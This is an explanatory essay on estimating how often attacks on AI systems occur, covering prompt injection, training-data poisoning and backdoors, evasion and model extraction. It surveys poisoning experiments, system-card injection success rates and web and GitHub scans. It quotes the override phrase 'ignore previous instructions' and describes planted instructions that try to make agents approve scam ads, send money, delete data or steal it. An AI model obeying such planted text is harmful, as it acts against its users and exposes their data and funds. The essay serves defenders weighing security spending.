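# Prioritising Attacks on AI Systems When Nobody Knows How Often They Happen

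## What a base rate is and why attacks on AI systems rarely have one

Attacks on AI systems are deliberate attempts to make a machine-learning model misbehave or to copy it without permission. Researchers have studied them for more than a decade and have shown in laboratories that many of them work, but for most attacks nobody has counted how often they happen to systems in real use. An organisation with a limited security budget therefore has to choose which attacks to guard against first without the frequency figures that a fire insurer or a bank's fraud department would start from.

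A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined population over a defined period, before considering the details of a particular case. For car theft, the police count the thefts in a year and a licensing office counts the registered cars. Dividing thefts by cars gives the rate, which can be expressed as thefts per thousand cars per year. An owner can start from that rate and adjust it for the neighbourhood and the lock. The calculation requires both counts, and they must cover the same cars and the same year.

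Prevalence and attempt rate are easy to confuse. Prevalence is the share of a population (pages, hosts, deployments) in which an attack is present at one moment. The attempt rate is how many times a year someone tries a given attack on a given system. Suppose one web page in 100,000 carries hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. An assistant that reads 200 pages a year will almost certainly not encounter one. A crawler that reads ten million pages picked at random will encounter about a hundred, though real crawlers don't pick pages at random. The two systems have very different attempt rates even though the prevalence is the same. Web scans, such as the one in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), measure prevalence.

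### Four families of attack, and what a threat model leaves out

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or email, to make the system act for someone other than its user. Many applications combine the developer's instructions and a stranger's text in one block of ordinary language. The attack works because, as Khodayari and colleagues explain, these applications have no reliable way to keep the two apart.

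Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is poisoning that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears, so the model otherwise performs normally.

Evasion means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker might change a few bytes of a malicious file so that a detector classifies it as clean. The attacker needs only a way to submit the altered input and does not modify the model.

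Model extraction, also called a distillation attack, means copying a model's abilities by querying it at scale and training another model on the answers. The original still works, but its owner loses the advantage of being the only one with those abilities.

Security engineers usually begin from a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) treats a threat model as a precondition for examining a system's security at all. In AI research, threat models usually describe the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). To use a backdoor, for example, an attacker must be able to alter some of the training data and later submit an input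 containing the trigger.

A threat model describes what could happen, and it can be correct in every line without showing how often it happens. Grosse and colleagues matched the threat models of the six most studied attacks against a survey of 271 practitioners and found that all six apply in practice, but this finding doesn't rank them. They also argue that the analysis should include costs, because attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost, and defenders pay for a defence only when it costs less than the damage it prevents, weighted by the chance of that damage. Estimating that chance requires a base rate, which attacks on AI systems rarely have.

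### Expected loss as a product of three factors

The condition becomes easier to work with as a product:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × share of attempts that succeed × loss per success

Each factor needs different evidence. The attempt rate depends on the behaviour of strangers, so a defender needs observations from the field, such as logs, incident reports and decoy systems that record what strangers try on them. Most laboratory tests measure the conditional success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, but the results are informative only to the extent that the test attacks resemble real ones. The loss per success depends mostly on what the system can reach and what a clean-up costs, which an organisation can estimate from its own accounts. A defender can therefore work on the last two factors internally.

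In an invented example, a firm runs an assistant that reads incoming email and can look up customer records. Its testers find that 2% of emails with hidden instructions succeed, and its accountants put the loss per success at $50,000, so each attempt costs the firm $1,000 on average. Nobody knows how many attempts to expect, and the security team could reasonably argue for anything from one a year to a thousand. Without a base rate, the firm can only estimate that its expected yearly loss is between $1,000 and $1 million.

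Suppose a vendor offers a defence for $30,000 a year and, for simplicity, that it stops every attempt. The defence saves more than it costs if there are more than 30 attempts a year. This threshold is called the break-even rate, and here it falls in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. More laboratory work would not help much. If the true success rate turned out to be 4%, the expected loss per attempt would double and the break-even rate would fall to 15, which is still well inside the range.

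The calculation also assumes that a single average can represent each factor. That can mislead, because a thousand copies of a clumsy mass email and one message written for this firm will differ in how often they succeed and in what they cost. Where the attackers differ that much, the firm should do the calculation separately for each kind and add the results.

### Ordinary software flaws, where somebody keeps count

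For ordinary software, defenders can see at least part of what attackers do. When someone finds a flaw in a program, an authorised body (often the vendor, sometimes a research group) gives it a public identifier called a CVE number, so that everyone can count the same flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of the flaws that attackers have used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

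CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a vulnerability: a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count, including those against a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers. Scanning for the flaw does not count, and a researcher's working demonstration does not either. Most published evidence about attacks on AI consists of such demonstrations.

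Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reported in mid-November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new security flaws that year, more than double the total for 2025. About 1.4% of them, or 1,363, were in VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*.

The 1.4% figure is less reliable as a base rate than it looks, though it is far more than anyone has for prompt injection. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's half-yearly analysis (Garrity, 2026), calculates it by dividing the number of flaws newly listed as exploited in a period by the number published in that period. The two groups only partly overlap, because attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after publication. The ratio fell from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first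 half of 2026. In the latest half-year, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% while published flaws rose by 45%, so the ratio fell even though attackers exploited more new flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows the two counts side by side without dividing them. One reason it gives is that more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which increases the count of published flaws regardless of what attackers do.

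Trackers also disagree about the numerator. VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat analysts counted 141 from January to August. CISA had added 324 to its catalogue by 27 November, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). VulnCheck's 1,363 by mid-November is hard to reconcile with its 495 at the end of June, unless listings sped up sharply or the two figures count different things. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) cites evidence of a much higher figure, about 12,000 flaws under exploitation every month. Most of those must be old, since that is roughly three times the number of flaws published in an average month of 2025.

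Jacobs works on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which turns such records into forecasts. Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* defines the score as a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw in the next 30 days. Version 5, released in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that this version scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous one, on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1. The firm trains the model and sells support for it, so it is evaluating its own product. But the forecasts can be checked, because every month produces a new record of which flaws attackers targeted.

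Even so, "exploited" in these data means exploited somewhere. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study of EPSS's performance, found that attacks using half of all exploited flaws were seen in no more than 0.02% of organisations, and that fewer than 5% of the flaws were used against more than one organisation in ten. If a company used 1.4% as its own chance of being attacked through a given flaw, its estimate would usually be far too high. Consistent with this, under the directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, federal agencies rank patches by whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the affected machine faces the public internet, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much damage would follow.

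### Why attacks on AI systems lack such figures

Nothing of this sort exists for the four families of attack, though some figures could be mistaken for it. Garrity counts 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. One of those products was Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, where attackers used an ordinary bug in the software around a model to break in, steal credentials and install software to mine cryptocurrency. A hidden instruction in an email needs no such bug, and no patch removes the weakness it relies on, because, as Rescorla writes, nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk that hostile input will make a model misbehave. CISA's catalogue could list one product's fixable weakness to prompt injection, but not the technique itself.

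The denominator, meaning the number of systems or organisations exposed to an attack, is the first thing missing. VulnCheck can search the public internet for machines that still run a vulnerable program. But outsiders can't see whether a company lets others contribute to its training data, and they usually can't see whether its assistant reads mail from strangers. Grosse and colleagues describe the number of organisations open to poisoning as unknown, along with the number of systems to which an attacker could submit an altered input. Practitioners' answers give some idea of the proportions, but there is no register of AI deployments.

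The numerator is hard to count because many successful attacks leave no trace that anyone would recognise. An extraction attack can look like heavy use by a customer. A backdoored model passes its tests because the tests do not contain the trigger. Successful evasion of a detector produces no alert. Prompt injection may leave odd behaviour in a log, but models also behave oddly when nobody is attacking them. Rescorla points out that many models respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so an investigator who replays a suspicious email and sees nothing happen has learned little.

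Victims who do notice have little duty to report. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and these too mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. Neither law would ordinarily cover a prompt injection that copies a sales team's inbox. If personal data leaked, privacy law might require notification, and the case would then be counted as a data breach.

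The lack of a legal duty probably matters less, though, than the fact that few outsiders yet watch for attacks on models. Software exploitation became countable largely because outsiders watch for it. Garrity names 79 sources that were first to report an exploited flaw in the first half of 2026, and CISA ranked only sixth among them, behind security firms and groups that run their own sensors. VulnCheck keeps real vulnerable machines online, and on those machines it saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws.

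There has also been little time to collect data. VulnCheck can group exploited flaws by publication date back to 2020, and Garrity still considers it too early to judge how attackers will treat the flaws of 2026. Assistants that read a user's mail and act on it have been in wide use for a much shorter period, and they change more easily. A flawed version of a program stays the same until someone patches it, so observations of it add up. A provider can replace the model behind an assistant without the customer doing anything, and the success rate measured on the old model then no longer applies. Connecting the assistant to a payment system immediately changes the loss per success, and very likely changes the attempt rate once attackers hear of it. A rate that took two years to measure might therefore describe a system that is no longer in use.

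### A low rate and an unknown one

A low rate and an unknown rate can look identical in a security report, because both can appear as zero. If sensors around the world have monitored a published flaw in a widely used program for a year and recorded no attempts to exploit it, the attempt rate is low, at least for now. But if the companies in an industry have no way to find backdoors in their training data, the fact that none has ever reported one gives almost no information about how often they occur.

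Whether the firm with the email assistant should buy the defence depends on this difference. If good monitoring at similar firms had put the attempt rate between one and five a year, the expected loss would be at most $5,000, and a $30,000 defence would be a waste of money. With a range from one to a thousand, an empty incident log supports neither buying nor declining. Treating an unknown rate as a high one would be just as much of a mistake, though a frightening demonstration makes it tempting. One confirmed attack on a comparable firm should hardly change an estimate based on years of monitoring, but it might be the best evidence available where there was no monitoring.

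## What a laboratory success rate tells a defender

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible under the conditions the researchers set, but not whether anyone will try it or whether a particular company's system meets those conditions. For instance, if a test lets the attacker alter training data, its success rate has little relevance to a firm that trains only on its own sensor readings, and much more to one that trains on posts from a public forum.

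### Poisoning with 250 documents

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) changed the estimate of how much material an attacker would need to poison a language model's training data. Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute carried out the study. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption an attacker needs more poisoned material for a larger model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length used in the study.

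The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Larger models received proportionally more clean data. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents linked a trigger phrase to random text, so a backdoored model would write gibberish when the phrase appeared. The team compared outputs with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, by more than 50.

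With 250 documents, the attack worked on models of every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it did not work reliably on any model. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens, about 600 times less than the old assumption required.

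Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) so that it refused harmful requests unless the trigger appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

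The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it directly on a freshly trained model. Anthropic describes the behaviour as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Commercial models go through post-training, the later stages that make them helpful and teach them to refuse. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted earlier would survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. They say they did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish.

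So the study lowered the estimate of how many documents a poisoner needs, but it didn't look at whether anyone has tried. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle was always getting material into the data a developer selects, not producing enough documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a common training dataset, which would have met even the old 0.1% requirement. If that estimate is right, the new finding matters most for attackers who can alter much less of the data.

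Publishing research on an attack could change how often people attempt it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their paper might encourage attackers, but they judged that warning defenders was worth the risk. Without counts of poisoning attempts from before and after October 2025, nobody can tell whether the paper encouraged attackers.

A company that trains its own models can still use the result when setting limits on outside data. A limit on the number of unchecked documents would fit the evidence better than a limit on their share, because a rule that outsiders may supply at most 1% of the documents would still allow 10,000 in a dataset of a million.

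### How well research assumptions match practice

A 2023 survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues asked whether outsiders could reach their company's training data, submit inputs or query the model. The answers suggested that typical research papers assumed attackers could do more than they can in practice. Papers on poisoning and backdoors assumed control over unrealistically large fractions of the training data. Papers on model extraction, and on evasion by attackers without inside knowledge, assumed more queries than real systems would usually allow. Outsiders generally either could query the model and see its outputs or had no access at all.

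The 250-document study weakens part of this reassurance. Grosse and colleagues described a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the data, which was too little for most academic attacks at the time. For a large language model, 1% could now be far more than enough. The mismatch shrank because researchers found an attack that needs less data, and the companies' practices may not have changed.

The survey also provides little evidence about assistants built on a purchased model. Grosse and colleagues wanted people who worked directly with models or data, so they did not send the questionnaire to anyone who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

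*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% dealt with computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on standard benchmarks. Apruzzese and colleagues object that a deployed model is only one component of a larger system. Papers on evading spam filters, for example, tend to assume a single classifier whose verdict the sender sees at once. In a real system, other software may filter the input before it reaches the model, and the sender may learn the outcome late or never. Someone who can beat the model alone may therefore fail against the system. An attacker may also succeed without beating the model, by going through another component. The review found a growing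 number of papers that consider this.

Both studies describe research from before companies widely connected language models to email and payment systems, and there is little newer evidence of the same kind. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited through a 2023 conference. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. The sample is very small, and the respondents' concern doesn't show whether research assumptions hold.

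Changes in how developers test for prompt injection are more informative. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which participants attacked AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) through the material the agents read. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. Gray Swan built a benchmark from its competitions, with scenarios that cover coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen. These scenarios are much closer to a deployed system than an isolated image classifier is, but the assumptions about the attacker are still generous.

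### Reading the figures in a system card

Developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how it behaved before release. The figures below, from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, show how often attackers got two Anthropic models to follow an injected instruction.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
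| Fixed attacks, success within 1 attempt | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Fixed attacks, success within 15 attempts | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Earlier automated attacker, share of attempts | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 0.39% | 2.05% |
| Stronger automated attacker, share of attempts | 90.93% | 56.87% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 18.21% | 12.80% |

Most of the variation comes from the attacker. For the fixed attacks, Gray Swan replayed 1,804 from its competitions, chosen because they worked across several models. The automated attacker, Shade, improves its attacks through practice. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. When Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and the ranking of the two models reversed.

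Anthropic calls the threat model behind these adaptive tests "deliberately permissive". Attackers outside a laboratory usually can't practise on the system they mean to attack, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be detected. So 90.93% is probably a poor estimate of the share of attempts that would succeed against an ordinary firm. The fixed attacks may be a poor guide too, because skilled people wrote them and Gray Swan kept the ones that transferred well. Injections collected from real web pages would give a more direct estimate of what most assistants face today.

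A defender also needs to check whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios. The 2.68% for Opus 5 is the share of attempts that succeeded, but Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario, and at least one succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. With the stronger attacker and the extra safeguards, 18.21% of attempts succeeded, including at least one in every scenario.

Those safeguards include software that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. A company that builds its own assistant should find out which safeguards it will have and which model will answer. During the earlier Shade test, a separate filter meant to stop people from using the model for hacking redirected 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests, and no attack succeeded in those. The 9.26% is therefore almost entirely a measurement of Opus 4.8, for which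 VentureBeat had earlier reported 7.03% against a Shade attacker in coding.

Success rates also vary by task. For an older model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in a restricted coding environment, but a 17.8% success rate on a single attempt when the model operated a computer through its screen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successes against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That is a good result, but if one scenario in 43 were vulnerable, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no successes in 129. The result also covers only the attacks in that test.

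Comparisons over time or between companies are less reliable still. The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% within 15 attempts, whereas the September card gives 4.8%. In between, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably explains most of the increase. According to the September card, the best competing model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the competitors through their public services, which may include additional safeguards. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes its figure from OpenAI's own tests. The remaining 2.87% is comparable with Anthropic's figures only if the attacks and the number of attempts were similar.

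A model can do well overall and still have a new weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but notes one situation where it follows malicious instructions more often than previous models. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says this happens when the instructions are in text that users paste in themselves. A firm whose staff copy suspicious emails into a chat window would care more about that exception than about the overall result.

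### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once, so a small success rate per attempt can add up to a large risk. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − s)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)^k

With s = 1% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

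Whether or not the attempts are independent, the expected number of successes is k × s, which is one in this example. A firm that loses a similar amount from each success can therefore multiply attempts, success rate and loss as before, without this formula. The formula matters when the first success does nearly all the damage, for example when a single hijacked assistant copies the entire customer database.

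Real results often differ from the formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in Gray Swan's tests of that older model, the attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. With a 4.7% success rate for one attempt, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

This is probably because an average combines easy and hard cases. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed against half of all systems and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each system the attacker has breached 43% of them, not the 63% the formula gives. The risk is about 87% for a firm in the weak half and zero for any other firm. The earlier Shade test of Opus 5 shows a similar split, with 13 of the 40 scenarios withstanding all 200 attempts. If every scenario had shared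 the average rate of 2.68%, we would expect fewer than one to do so. A firm will learn more from repeatedly testing its own assistant than from putting a published average into the formula.

Independence can fail in other ways. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts, so the formula gives too low a figure. A defender who notices the failures may block the attacker long before the hundredth attempt. If someone sends the same message to a thousand inboxes that one model reads, the copies will tend to either mostly work or mostly fail.

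### Why test against the worst case

Developers still have good reasons to test against stronger attackers than they expect to meet. A defence may stay in place for years while attackers improve. Based on the earlier Shade test, a developer would have expected about one attempt in 37 to succeed against Opus 5 in those scenarios, but a better-trained attacker then succeeded nine times in ten. Attackers outside the laboratory could make similar progress. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security, and cites research from 2025 in which adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection. Apruzzese and colleagues, who want more research on ordinary attackers, accept that nobody can rule out more powerful ones in future.

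The argument is stronger for prompt injection than for poisoning, because someone planting instructions in a web page can wait until a defence is in use and then look for a way around it. A poisoner has to choose the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model, which is why Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders.

A worst-case test can also determine an attack's priority without a base rate. If a very capable attacker with many attempts almost never succeeds, cruder attackers should do no better, and the defender can spend the money elsewhere even if attempts are common. This holds only if the test attacker is close to the worst case. Shade's earlier version was already adaptive, yet its results were little help in predicting how the next version would perform.

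A high worst-case success rate is harder to use. At a 2% success rate, the firm with the email assistant would break even on the defence at 30 attempts a year. At 90%, it would break even at two attempts every three years. The lower rate fits crude mass emails, and the higher one fits an attacker who has studied this particular assistant. To choose between them, the firm has to estimate how often each kind of attacker will try, including whether a skilled one would bother with the assistant when there are easier ways to reach the same records.

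## How attacks in the field are counted and what the counts miss

A defender who wants to know how often attackers try a given technique can look at scans of public pages, security companies' records, incident databases and surveys of practitioners. These sources count different things, and few of their numbers come with a denominator that a defender could use.

### Scanning the web for known phrases

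Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, for instructions addressed to AI systems. They processed 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of the October 2025 edition. They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and swapped in other verbs and nouns to produce a list of 3,963 text indicators.

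The search produced 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so the team grouped similar matches and reviewed them, partly by hand, to separate instructions meant for a machine from text that only quotes them. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The prevalence follows by division:

9,676 pages ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 per million pages

285 hosts ÷ 24.8 million ≈ 11.5 per million hosts

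The page rate depends on far fewer site owners' decisions than the number of pages suggests. An affected host has 34 affected pages on average, and some have many more. One template, which asks an AI to tell a story about a given topic, appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts. A couple of site owners could therefore visibly change the page rate.

It also matters who wrote the text. Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties place on platforms, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8%, on 127 pages, were in comments, forum posts and the like. So a defender who mainly worries about strangers leaving instructions in the comments of trustworthy sites should start from a rate of about one page in nine million.

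Khodayari and colleagues call their prevalence estimate a lower bound. Their indicators miss instructions that are disguised, placed inside images, or written in unfamiliar wording or other languages. Common Crawl mostly lacks pages behind a login. A site operator could also show an injection only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl's crawler a clean page.

But this is a lower bound on instructions to AI systems of every kind, including harmless ones, so 8 per million could be too high as an estimate of malicious instructions. The team also accepted every match in an HTTP header (technical information that a server sends before the page itself) without individual review, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. That is probably right, but it means the confirmed total includes matches that nobody checked individually.

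### What the instructions ask for

To study aims, the team added 3,312 confirmed cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. These cases can't be used to calculate prevalence because the team found them by searching for the indicators, not by scanning a known number of pages. The combined dataset has 15,387 cases on 2,042 hosts. The rows below add up to more than the total number of cases because one case can have several aims.

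| Aim | Cases | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify data protection and bot detection as defensive. To protect data, a site might forbid AI systems to reuse someone's biography. To detect bots, a form might contain an instruction for any AI to include a particular word, which shows that an AI filled it in.

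Disruption is classified as offensive, but most of it consists of requests for random numbers or nonsense. Disruption and data protection are each so common that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have both. Much of the largest category therefore probably comes from site owners trying to keep scrapers away from their content. Attempts to steal data, which a company would care about most, make up less than 0.1% of the cases.

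The 15,387 cases are also not all independent. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of them, and one template appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all the hosts. Perhaps one operator or one piece of server software put it there.

A scan of a single month can't show how often people plant new instructions, because prevalence also depends on how long the text stays up. The team checked older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from about a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. That share is high partly because a snapshot is much more likely to catch an injection that stays up for a year than one that stays up for three days. Scans could miss a short criminal campaign that starts and ends between two editions of Common Crawl.

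Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injected instructions work. They took 100 distinct prompts from the dataset, presented each page in four formats to 13 models, and asked for a summary. The model followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials (1.6%). Small open models did so in 4.2% of trials and closed commercial models in 0.6%. The rate also depended on the format. It was 3.9% when the model received only the page's text and 0.2% when it received the server's complete raw response. About a quarter of the raw-response trials ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model, so the 0.2% figure makes the models look more resistant than they are.

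Unlike the attacks in most laboratory tests, these were attacks that people had published. But a company can't treat the trials' success rate as its own, because the team counted each distinct prompt once, however common it was, and measured changes to a summary. They did not test whether an agent with access to email or payments would do anything harmful.

### A rise without a total

In April 2026 Google published a scan of the same archive. Each monthly edition of the archive contains two to three billion pages. Google's analysts searched for common injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the document around it, then reviewed the results by hand. As in the other scan, most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection.

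Google's analysts found prompt injections written as pranks, to guide AI summaries, to get assistants to promote a business, and to deter AI systems from reading a site. One of the deterrents sent the AI to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and the example Google shows was evidently a site author's experiment. Others told the AI to delete the user's files, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed. Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, even though researchers had published working data-theft prompts in 2025.

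Google repeated the scan on several editions and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the number of cases in either month. Chance alone could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33, but not a rise from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also doesn't state whether it adjusted for the size of each edition, and editions can differ by up to a billion pages. The direction of the change is useful to know, but a defender can't calculate a rate from it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* made a stronger claim, describing the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

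Common Crawl leaves out most social media, which Google set aside for a separate study that does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The omission could be large. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) analysed 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and classified 13,799 of them (about 10%) as injections, more than 10,000 times the page prevalence in Common Crawl. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Keane's student paper uses its own classification scheme and agents talking to one another constantly give each other instructions, but they do suggest that where researchers scan can matter more than how well they scan.

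### Security-company records

Security companies have data that a public archive lacks, because their products inspect live traffic and suspicious sites. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, draws on this data, known as telemetry. It describes 12 cases briefly and one at length, a scam page selling "military glasses". The page contained hidden text telling AI systems that check advertisements to approve it, in 24 separate attempts that used different kinds of concealment. Unit 42 considers this the first reported real-world injection designed to get past an AI ad reviewer, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed reviewer.

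The other cases vary widely. One site tried to make an agent send $5,000 through an online payment service, and a spa wanted only positive reviews. A blogger hid a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates severity by what the author seems to want, so a hidden line saying "delete your database" counts as critical whether or not any agent that reads it has access to a database.

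Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 does not give the number of detections or the number of pages it examined, so 28.6% could mean 60 detections or 60,000. Even with both numbers, to estimate how common attacks are, a defender would need to know how the company chose those pages, since a security product directs much of its scanning at sites that already look suspicious.

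Comparing Unit 42's cases with the web scan shows how much selection might affect the counts. In Unit 42's records, 37.8% of injections were in plain, visible text, compared with 1.5% (236 of 15,387) in the scan by Khodayari and colleagues. Commands such as deleting a database made up about 1% of the scan's cases, while data destruction made up 14.2% of Unit 42's. The categories don't match exactly, but differences this large probably mean that the two teams were looking at different populations. Unit 42's cases are good evidence that some criminals have begun to try prompt injection, but we can't reliably estimate from them how many have.

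### A census of one platform

The most complete count so far covers GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, and many projects now use AI agents to sort these issues and review proposed changes. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected every public issue and proposed change created from June through September 2026, about 95 million items. They added about 48 million issues, comments and other items from an archive of GitHub activity.

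They first tried the usual method, searching one month of data for 3,721 phrases. After they excluded the output of review tools and text written by the projects' owners, 116 of the 123 remaining matches were false alarms. So they searched instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to an agent.

About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two AI models in turn reduced these to 13,141 items that seemed to address an AI. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from a project's own form, which GitHub copies into every new item. Reviewers read the remaining 5,251 one by one and confirmed 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems. Only 43 of these were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items overall.

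The second model labelled 1,019 of the manually reviewed items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed on only 32. They found another 11 attacks among items the model had labelled as something milder. Without the manual review, the count would have been about 24 times too high and would still have left out a quarter of the real attacks.

Even the count of 43 depends on what Nakibly and Babo chose to include. They excluded harmless tests that were labelled as tests. They kept probes that send data to public request-collecting services. Researchers like to use these services, but they would work just as well for stealing data, so some of the 43 may be the work of researchers. They also excluded instructions in plain view, which would lower the count.

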